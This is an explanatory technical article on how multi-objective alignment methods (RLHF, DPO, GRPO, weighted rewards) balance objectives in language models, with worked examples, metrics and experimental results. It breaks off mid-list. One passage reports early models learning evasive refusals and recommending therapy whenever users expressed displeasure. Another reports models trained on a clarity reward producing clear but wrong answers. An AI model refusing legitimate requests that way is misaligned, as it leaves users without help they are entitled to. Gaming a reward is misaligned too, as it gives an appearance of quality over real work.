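# Do multi-objective alignment methods balance performance across tasks in language models?

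## How language models are trained on several objectives

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, tell the truth, refuse dangerous requests, write working code and so on. Multi-objective alignment tries to improve several of these qualities in one model at the same time. Often some scores rise while others stay flat or fall, even when the model was good at everything to begin with. Most proposed remedies modify a few standard training procedures, so this section describes those procedures first.

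### From instructions to rewards

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers a request instead of merely continuing the text. Many later experiments skip this step and start from a published instruction-tuned model. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026), for example, starts from two small ones, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

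What follows is preference optimisation, which trains the model on judgements of which answer is better. Its raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two answers, of which a judge prefers one, $y_w$ (the winner), to the other, $y_l$ (the loser). The judge can be a person or another language model. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that the judge prefers one answer:

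$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's on the same prompt, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point difference raises that to 88%. The chance depends only on the difference, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another cannot be used to judge which answer was better.

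Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn high rewards. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how much the trained model differs from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers from the trained model, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for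 the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and without a penalty the language model may collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

The penalty's practical importance varies a lot. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a reward point. They suspected that they could have dropped it.

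People preferred GPT-3's answers after reinforcement learning, but its scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found a severe tax in their small models, but their two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on average on standard language tests.

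### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a loop in which the language model keeps generating answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF expression above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

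where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, which nobody can cheaply compute, is the same for both answers in a pair. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model, the reference model and the pairs:

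$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The fraction in $h(y)$ divides an answer's current probability by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of this fraction is $h(y)$, and $\beta\, h(y)$ acts as the reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward between winner and loser into a probability that the winner is preferred. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is high. With a larger $\beta$, the same departure from the reference model makes a bigger difference in reward, so a smaller departure is enough to fit the pairs.

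Before training, the fraction equals 1 for both answers, so the probability that the winner wins is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ in their experiments. At that value, if training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the probability that the winner wins rises to two thirds and the loss falls to about 0.41.

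The gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters, raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. It gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Many variants have since appeared, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the part of the loss that each one changes.

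### Groups of answers and their advantages

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. Developers now commonly use both. *WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as typical parts of current training recipes. One widely used reinforcement learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

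For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers; DeepSeek used 64. A reward model scores each answer, or a program does where it can check the result. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which expresses how much better the answer did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. If the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, every token in it gets the same advantage. A clipping rule removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update, and a KL penalty again keeps the model close to the reference model. The older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm needs a second network, typically about as big as the language model, to estimate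 the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate instead.

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. If one answer is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to prompts on which nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong. For example, if only one of 64 answers is correct, its advantage is almost 8.

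### Reward vectors, weights and the Pareto front

All of this assumes one reward per answer. With several objectives, each answer gets a list of rewards, one for each quality, and this list is the reward vector. Training still needs a single number to push up, and the common way to get one is the weighted sum, which the literature calls linear scalarization. In the notation of Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, the score of an answer is

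$$s(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_M r_M(x,y),$$

with a weight $\lambda_m$ for each of the $M$ objectives. In GRPO this score can take the place of the single reward. In DPO the sum moves to the losses. Each objective has its own pairs and its own DPO loss, and training minimises the weighted total.

Take helpfulness and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A thorough but long answer might have the reward vector (0.9, 0.3), which equal weights of 0.5 turn into a score of 0.6. Averaging over many prompts gives such a vector for a whole model. Suppose that four training runs have produced these four:

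| Model | Helpfulness | Brevity | Score, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Score, weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Score, weights 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition for losses, and it is restated here for rewards. B dominates D, so someone who cares only about these two qualities has no reason to choose D. No model in the table dominates A, B or C. If these four were the only models available, A, B and C would make up the Pareto front, the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

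Which of the three models on the front is best depends on the weights. B scores highest with equal weights, A with a heavy weight on helpfulness, and C with a heavy weight on brevity. Equal weights also give A and D the same score, although D, unlike A, is wasteful. In this table, every model on the front wins under some choice of weights, but that is not true in general. Training on a weighted sum can also let the score on one objective fall during training.

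### Several objectives or several tasks

People use "multi-objective" loosely for two situations. In the first, one answer has several scores. Lu and Jiang trained models on maths problems and scored each solution for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. These objectives can conflict within a single answer, since a solution that skips a step to save words may go wrong. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives a starker example, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other complies with a complete, well-organised response. The complying answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so the same two answers form two preference pairs in opposite order.

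In the other situation, a model is trained on several tasks, each with its own prompts and score. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with data for maths, coding, instruction following and general conversation. A coding prompt has no maths score, so no single answer has to satisfy both, and in principle a model could answer every prompt perfectly. If coding improves while maths gets worse, the cause lies in the parameters that the tasks share or in how training is divided among them. Here developers can change each task's share of the prompts as well as the weight on its reward.

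Training on one task can also improve performance on others. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English-language maths benchmarks, and *DeepSeekMath* reports gains on every benchmark it evaluated, including Chinese ones. These benchmarks all tested mathematics, though, so the result is only weak evidence about less similar tasks.

Many balancing methods come from multi-task learning, an older field that studies how to train one network on several tasks. Lu and Jiang note that researchers developed these methods mainly for supervised training and have largely not tested them in the reinforcement learning of language models. A method that works for three scores on one answer may not work for three separate tasks, and vice versa.

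### The datasets that recur

Much of the evidence relies on a few public datasets. The oldest, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, falls between the two situations. It covers two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for each on separate prompts. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. The dataset has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), for example, still uses it.

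The same work by Bai and colleagues was early to describe the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, although models trained on a mixture of the data learned to judge both. During reinforcement learning, some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues' explanation was that "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already scores well on harmlessness, while being helpful takes skill. Their data collection made the problem worse because workers kept choosing the more harmful answer, which left few examples of good replies late in a hostile conversation. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

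So that first measurement reflects both a real conflict and an accident of how the data was collected. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still finds the conflict in reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two qualities are not simple opposites, since in the same experiments, reward models trained on harmlessness were better than those trained on helpfulness at spotting answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise.

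In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) at Peking University avoided the problem of separate prompts. They collected 166,800 comparisons, including a set that ranks the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also collected single overall judgements, which leave the trade-off to the annotator. When a model built on Llama 2 was trained on the separate rankings, its answers were judged more harmless than those of the model without this training 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the single judgements. Helpfulness was also slightly higher with the separate rankings. However, the two runs used different algorithms, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the labels.

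*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and four answers to each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4, rather than human judges, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To use these scores for DPO, Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared all six pairs of answers for each prompt, separately for each objective, and threw out ties. This left more pairs for some objectives than for others, so they repeated examples from the smaller sets.

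*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company Nvidia, published 37,120 answers that people scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people rated every answer. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 return five scores, one for each quality, which makes them a working example of a reward vector. The five qualities are far from independent. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, but correctness has one of 0.94, so a method can raise helpfulness and correctness together on this data with little need to balance them.

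## What balanced performance can mean

When researchers report that a method balances several objectives, they may have any of four demands in mind:

- No objective ends below its starting score.
- All objectives gain by similar amounts.
- The worst-objective score is as high as possible.
- Users can request any trade-off and get it.

A requested trade-off makes sense mainly when the objectives are scored on the same answer. A user may accept less detail for brevity, but someone with a coding question gains nothing from a model that is worse at coding in exchange for being better at maths. The other three demands also apply to separate tasks.

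### One model, three policies

Suppose a model scores 90, 85, 80 and 60 out of 100 on four behaviours. Training it separately with three methods produces three different models, which are called policies in reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Smallest change | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90, 85, 80, 60 | 78.75 | 60 | – | – |
| A | 96, 91, 86, 57 | 82.5 | 57 | −3 | 4.1% |
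| B | 91, 86, 81, 70 | 82.0 | 70 | +1 | 5.1% |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 80 | −10 | 4.1% |

Policy A has the best average, but it harms the behaviour that was already weakest. Policy B improves all four behaviours, and its average is only half a point lower than A's. Policy C has the best minimum, but it loses ten points on the strongest behaviour and five on the next strongest. Someone who will accept no losses would therefore choose B, while someone who cares only about the worst score would choose C.

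None of the three policies gains evenly. A's changes are 6, 6, 6 and −3, and B's are 1, 1, 1 and 10, so the largest and smallest changes differ by nine points in both cases. Which is more even depends on what counts as an equal gain.

### Headroom and ceilings

Going from 90 to 96 removes 60% of the errors, while going from 60 to 70 removes only 25%. Dividing each gain by the headroom, the distance between the starting score and 100, gives the share of errors removed:

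| Policy | Share of errors removed, by behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 40%, 30%, −7.5% | 31% |
| B | 10%, 7%, 5%, 25% | 12% |
| C | −100%, −33%, 0%, 50% | −21% |

On this scale, B is much more even than A, but A's half-point lead on the average becomes very large. C looks bad because it doubled the errors on the strongest behaviour. The two scales also give different targets. Adding five points everywhere would produce (95, 90, 85, 65), whereas removing a quarter of the errors everywhere would give (92.5, 88.75, 85, 70).

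A small gain on a strong objective is therefore weak evidence that training neglected it. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides an example, using a method that supplies hints to models that read images and text. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.98 points in the four combinations of model and benchmark that started at 85% or higher, and by 6.17 points in the other thirteen. When gains were divided by headroom, their link with starting accuracy was weak and not statistically significant. Seventeen combinations is a small sample, and the method uses hints rather than preference optimisation, but the same headroom arithmetic applies to both.

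An objective that starts at or near its maximum score has little or no room to improve, and sometimes the scoring rule causes that high start. Lu and Jiang gave an answer a conciseness score of 1 if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far. Before the first training step there was no such average, so every answer scored 1. Their harmlessness score started at 0.999 because the classifier behind it detects toxic language, and a polite answer to a dangerous request can pass. A flat or falling score would not show that the method had failed in either case.

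The highest achievable score can also be below 100. *KAIO* (2025), a Korean benchmark, notes that the errors remaining at very high scores often come from ambiguous questions and inconsistent labels. If four of every hundred questions had a wrong answer key, policy A's 96 would be a perfect result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the top systems' scores had bunched together, which can happen well below 100.

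### The demands as optimisation problems

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for one main objective while holding the others above chosen floors. In simplified notation, with $P_k(\pi)$ for the chance that a judge prefers the answer of policy $\pi$ to a comparison model's answer on objective $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_k(\pi) \ge b_k \;\text{ for } k = 2,\dots,K.$$

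If each floor $b_k$ is the reference model's value, this is the same as requiring no losses. The main objective needs no floor because the reference model already meets the conditions, so the best solution must do at least as well on that objective.

In practice, researchers have to decide what counts as a loss. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested each task at each difficulty level on 200 questions. With 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so A's fall from 60 to 57 could easily be chance. Many researchers don't check whether a difference could be chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

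For the worst-objective score, the problem is $\max_\theta \min_k J_k(\theta)$, where $J_k$ is the model's performance on objective or task $k$. Ramesh and colleagues start from a slightly different idea of balance. They maximise the average over tasks on condition that no two tasks differ by more than a set amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_k(\theta) - J_j(\theta)| \le \varepsilon.$$

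Policy C passes even with $\varepsilon = 0$, but so would a model that scored 50 on everything, so the average has to stay in the problem. A limit on gaps can also rule out harmless improvements. Suppose further training took C to (96, 91, 86, 80). No score has fallen, but the new model breaks a ten-point limit that C satisfied. The max-min rule has a milder flaw here, since it ranks the two models equally.

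Both formulas treat a score of 80 on one task as equal to a score of 80 on another, although a test's designer partly chooses how hard it is. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the nine tasks were easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of puzzle. The worst task was a hard version, which this design made almost certain.

Equal gains have a longer history in bargaining theory, where several parties divide a benefit and each has a fallback if they fail to agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats bargaining as multi-objective optimisation with a reference point, and compares three solutions. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain over the fallback. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could obtain.

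If the starting scores are the fallback, B's smallest gain is larger than A's or C's. B also wins on the product of the gains, $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 10 = 10$, because A and C are excluded for leaving some behaviour below its fallback. The product has a practical advantage when reward models use different scales, because multiplying one objective's rewards by ten can change which gain is smallest but not which policy has the largest product.

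The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is similar to equalising the share of errors removed, except that it uses the best obtainable score instead of 100. The difference matters when objectives compete within one answer. In Lu and Jiang's experiment on maths problems, training on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.36, while training on accuracy alone raised it to 0.54. Joint training therefore achieved about 35% of the gain needed for a perfect score, but 66% of the gain from training on accuracy alone.

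### Measures for a single model

The average score tests none of the four demands because, as Ramesh and colleagues point out, large gains on some tasks can make up for poor performance on others. The worst-objective score tests the demand of the same name, but it doesn't measure anything above the minimum, including the damage C did to two strong behaviours.

Average relative change divides each change by the score it started from:

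$$\Delta = \frac{100\%}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{new}_k - \text{old}_k}{\text{old}_k}.$$

This measure favours gains on weak tasks, since three points are worth 5% from a score of 60 and 3.3% from a score of 90. It comes closest to the demand for equal gains but doesn't test whether gains are equal. In the worked example, A and C get almost the same value, although A harmed the weakest behaviour and C harmed the two strongest. Very low starting scores distort the figure. Lu and Jiang's rise from 0.02 to 0.36 would count as a gain of about 1,700% and outweigh any changes in the other objectives. The value also depends on which scores are used as the old ones. Ramesh and colleagues used the scores of a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so a positive value there means an advantage over a rival method and need not mean that every task improved on its starting score.

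Net win rate is the percentage of comparisons a model wins minus the percentage it loses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the answers that had the highest total score in UltraFeedback. Comparing net win rates on each objective before and after training can show whether performance on any of them fell. But the metric does not measure how much better the winning answer was, and ties lower the highest rate a model can reach. About 47% of Gemma's honesty comparisons were ties, because many creative prompts contain no factual claims to check. If those ties persist, a model that won every other comparison would have a net win rate of only about 53%.

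Before training, the overall net win rate was 13.8% for Gemma and −64.1% for Qwen. Their best improvements were 2.3 and 4.7 points, respectively. Qwen's gain is about twice as large in points, but as a share of headroom, the distance from the starting rate to 100%, the gains are nearly equal, at 2.7% for Gemma and 2.9% for Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the small gains to the limited headroom of models that were already strong. That explanation is hard to accept for Qwen, which lost far more comparisons than it won before training.

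Drop from peak is an objective's highest score during training minus its final score, so it measures losses from the best point reached rather than from the start. Lu and Jiang count a drop as interference if it exceeds both a noise threshold and 15% of the range that the score covered during training, and if some other objective improves after the peak. The noise threshold is necessary because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually above the true score, so the measured scores show some drop even when true performance is flat.

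The measure does not account for a model's score before training. Under a weighted sum, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.02 accuracy on maths problems to about 0.50, then fell to 0.36. This fall counts as interference, although the model was still better at maths than before training. The instruction-tuned version started at 0.48, peaked between 0.53 and 0.58 under nearly every method, and ended between 0.38 and 0.46, which was worse than before training.

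### Measures for requested trade-offs

Testing whether users can get any trade-off they request requires a set of models, or one steerable model run with many different weights. The usual measure is hypervolume. Each result defines a box between its scores and a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the size of the region the boxes cover together. In the earlier example, the three models on the front have helpfulness and brevity scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.9). With (0, 0) as the reference point, their boxes cover an area of 0.63.

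The middle model alone covers 0.49. A model that gave every user this compromise, whatever weights they asked for, would therefore have 78% of the full set's hypervolume. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that this is a problem in practice. They trained agents to play three video games, and in two of them an agent that received no weights had a higher hypervolume than the steerable one.

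Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. For a single policy, it is the product of the policy's distances above that point. If the reference point is zero on all four behaviours, the hypervolumes of policies A, B and C are within 9% of one another. If it is the starting model, A and C get zero and B gets 10, the same values as their Nash products. *APEX* (2026), which is about image generation, uses the starting model for its main results and an early checkpoint to track later progress. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) sets the reference point slightly below the lowest scores of all the methods it compares, so adding one weak method can change every hypervolume.

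Lee and colleagues add three measures that take the request into account. For each set of weights, they run the model with those weights and compute the weighted sum of its scores. They report the average of these sums, the lowest sum, and the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose users request helpfulness only, equal weights and brevity only. A steerable model that answers each request with the most suitable of the three models above gets 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9. A model stuck at (0.7, 0.7) gets 0.7 each time. Both have the same lowest sum, and the stuck model's gap of zero looks better than the steerable model's 0.2. Only the average is higher for the steerable model, at 0.83 against 0.70. Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap can mean the model ignores the request, and they do not use the gap alone.

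A more direct test is whether an objective's score rises as its weight rises. de las Heras Molins and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores and weights are in exactly the same order. For one objective in the game Snake it was −0.66, so raising the objective's weight tended to lower its score. *One Model for All* (2026) similarly checks whether a language model's rewards rank in the same order as the requested weights. Because a rank correlation uses only the order, it can be perfect even if the score never moves by more than a hundredth. It therefore complements hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the results cover.

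### Why the Pareto front does not settle the matter

None of the policies A, B and C dominates another, so if they were the only ones available, all three would be on the Pareto front, including the one that harmed the weakest behaviour. A model that scored 100 on one behaviour and 10 on the rest would also be on the front, since no other model matches its 100. A model that scored 75 on all four behaviours would be perfectly even but off the front, because C beats it on every one.

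Vári-Kakas and colleagues distinguish moving closer to the front from moving along it. Going from the starting model to B improves every behaviour, so it is progress however the behaviours are weighted. Going from B to C raises the weakest behaviour's score by ten points but lowers the other three scores by a combined eighteen. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the developers need the model to do.

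## Why a weighted sum can improve some objectives and harm others

A weighted sum lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. With equal weights, a model that gains 0.3 on brevity and loses 0.2 on accuracy ends with a higher total, so training reinforces the change. The gains tend to come from whichever objective is easiest to improve. A model can learn to write shorter answers in a few updates, while learning to solve harder problems takes much longer. Bai and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the evasive refusals of their early models.

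Any weighted sum allows this compensation, but it doesn't always happen. Whether an objective falls depends on which of the model's own answers have the highest totals, and Lu and Jiang derived a formula for this.

### The covariance law

Take one prompt $x$, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the current model gives answer $y$. Lu and Jiang consider an idealised update, which picks a new distribution $q$ with a higher average total score $s$ but keeps it close to the current one:

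$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the update may go. This is the RLHF problem again, with the current model in place of the reference model, so the solution has the same form:

$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[e^{\eta s(x,y)}\big].$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is about $1 + \eta s$, and $Z$ is about $1 + \eta \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average total under the current model. Dividing one by the other gives

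$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(x,y) - \bar{s})\big].$$

Answers with an above-average total become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by the reward $r_m$ and summing over all answers gives the change in objective $m$:

$$\sum_y p^+(y)\, r_m(x,y) - \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(x,y) \;\approx\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim p}\big(r_m, s\big).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with high totals tend to score well on objective $m$, and negative if they tend to score badly. The sign of its average over prompts determines whether a small enough update raises or lowers the objective. Lu and Jiang call this the local covariance law. They also prove that it still holds with the clipping in GRPO, as long as clipping removes only a small part of the update.

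For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \lambda_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The first part is never negative, so an objective falls only if the other objectives lower it by more than this part raises it. That is more likely when the objective has a small weight or when the model's answers all score about the same on it. If every sampled solution to a maths problem is wrong, for example, the update for that prompt depends only on the other objectives. The covariances change with the answers the model gives, so an objective can rise early in training and fall later even if the rewards and weights stay the same.

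Developers can estimate how two objectives relate before training starts. Lee and colleagues used pairs of reward models to rank answers from a model that had not been optimised for either objective. The reward models systematically disagreed on dialogue prompts, so improving one objective usually worsens the other. They agreed about half the time on summaries, as two unrelated scores would.

The analysis above applies when several objectives score the same answer. If the tasks have separate prompts, a maths prompt has only a maths score, and the covariance of that score with the total is its variance multiplied by its weight, which cannot be negative. The law therefore does not predict that one task will harm another. Harm can still occur in practice because the tasks share parameters, whereas the idealised update changes the answers to each prompt independently.

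### A careful answer and a short one

Lu and Jiang work out the case of a model that has only two answers to a prompt. Suppose it gives each of these half the time:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Total, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Short | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the short answer has the higher total. The covariance between accuracy and the total is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.0 - 0.6) \times (0.60 - 0.75) = -0.015$, so accuracy falls. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds of the short answer by $e^{0.15}$, or about 1.16. After twenty updates, the model gives the short answer 95% of the time. Average accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.62, and brevity rises from 0.55 to 0.87. The total rises steadily from 0.68 to 0.74, so tracking it alone would not reveal the loss of accuracy.

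To reverse this, the accuracy weight $w$ must satisfy

$$w + 0.2(1-w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1-w),$$

which means $w > 0.7/1.1$, or about 0.64. The weight works more like a switch than a dial here. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 slows the shift to roughly a quarter of its speed, but the short answer still wins in the end.

A third possible answer is accurate and fairly brief, scoring 1.0 for accuracy and 0.7 for brevity. Its total under equal weights is 0.85, the highest of the three. If the model initially gives this answer 10% of the time and the other two 45% each, accuracy starts at 0.82 and falls to about 0.78 over the first eight updates, because the short answer at first gains more probability than the third. Accuracy then rises, passing its starting value after 17 updates and approaching 1. The covariance at the start predicts the early fall but not the final result.

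The outcome also depends on how often the model gives the best answer before training. If that rate is 10%, the third answer becomes more common than the short one after about 15 updates. If it is 0.1%, this takes about 62 updates. Real training may never reach that point, because it can only reward answers that the model samples, and with eight samples per prompt, an answer this rare appears in fewer than one group in a hundred.

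### Training on one objective at a time

When accuracy falls during joint training, the other objectives may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward. Lu and Jiang therefore trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, with each objective alone and with all three together. The figures are averages over three runs.

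| Training objective | Final accuracy | Drop from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy was similar under accuracy-only training (0.51) and joint training (0.47). The gap then widened to 0.176 by the end. About half of that gap comes from joint training's lower peak (0.50 instead of 0.59), and the other half from its larger drop afterwards. Accuracy-only training also fell 0.059 from its peak, so some of the drop under joint training is due to general instability, but less than half.

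Conciseness appears to be the main cause of the harm. Joint training cut answers to 113 tokens, compared with 505 under accuracy-only training. The conciseness rule compares each answer's length with the average of earlier ones, so as answers get shorter, the model has to write even less to earn the reward.

Clarity seems to conflict less with accuracy, since training on accuracy alone raised clarity to 0.893. But the clarity rule accepts any boxed answer with visible steps, right or wrong, and training on clarity alone produced clear but mostly wrong solutions. Lu and Jiang report no run that combined accuracy with just one of the other objectives, so the experiment doesn't show how much each of them contributed.

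### Where the law falls short

Lu and Jiang compared the covariances with the training results. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a word limit, they rewarded an instruction-tuned model for instruction following, helpfulness and conciseness. They used word count, capped at 150 words, as a stand-in for helpfulness, so it directly opposed conciseness. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, far more often than the other objectives did. The helpfulness score ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the instruction-following score rose by 0.19.

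This is weaker support than it seems. The average covariance for helpfulness was slightly positive, so a strict reading of the law predicted a small rise. The fall of 0.04 was also not much larger than the 0.03 spread between runs.

Other results clearly don't fit. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak although its covariance was positive on almost every prompt. In single runs with an instruction-tuned model, the same happened on two other datasets:

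- On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.
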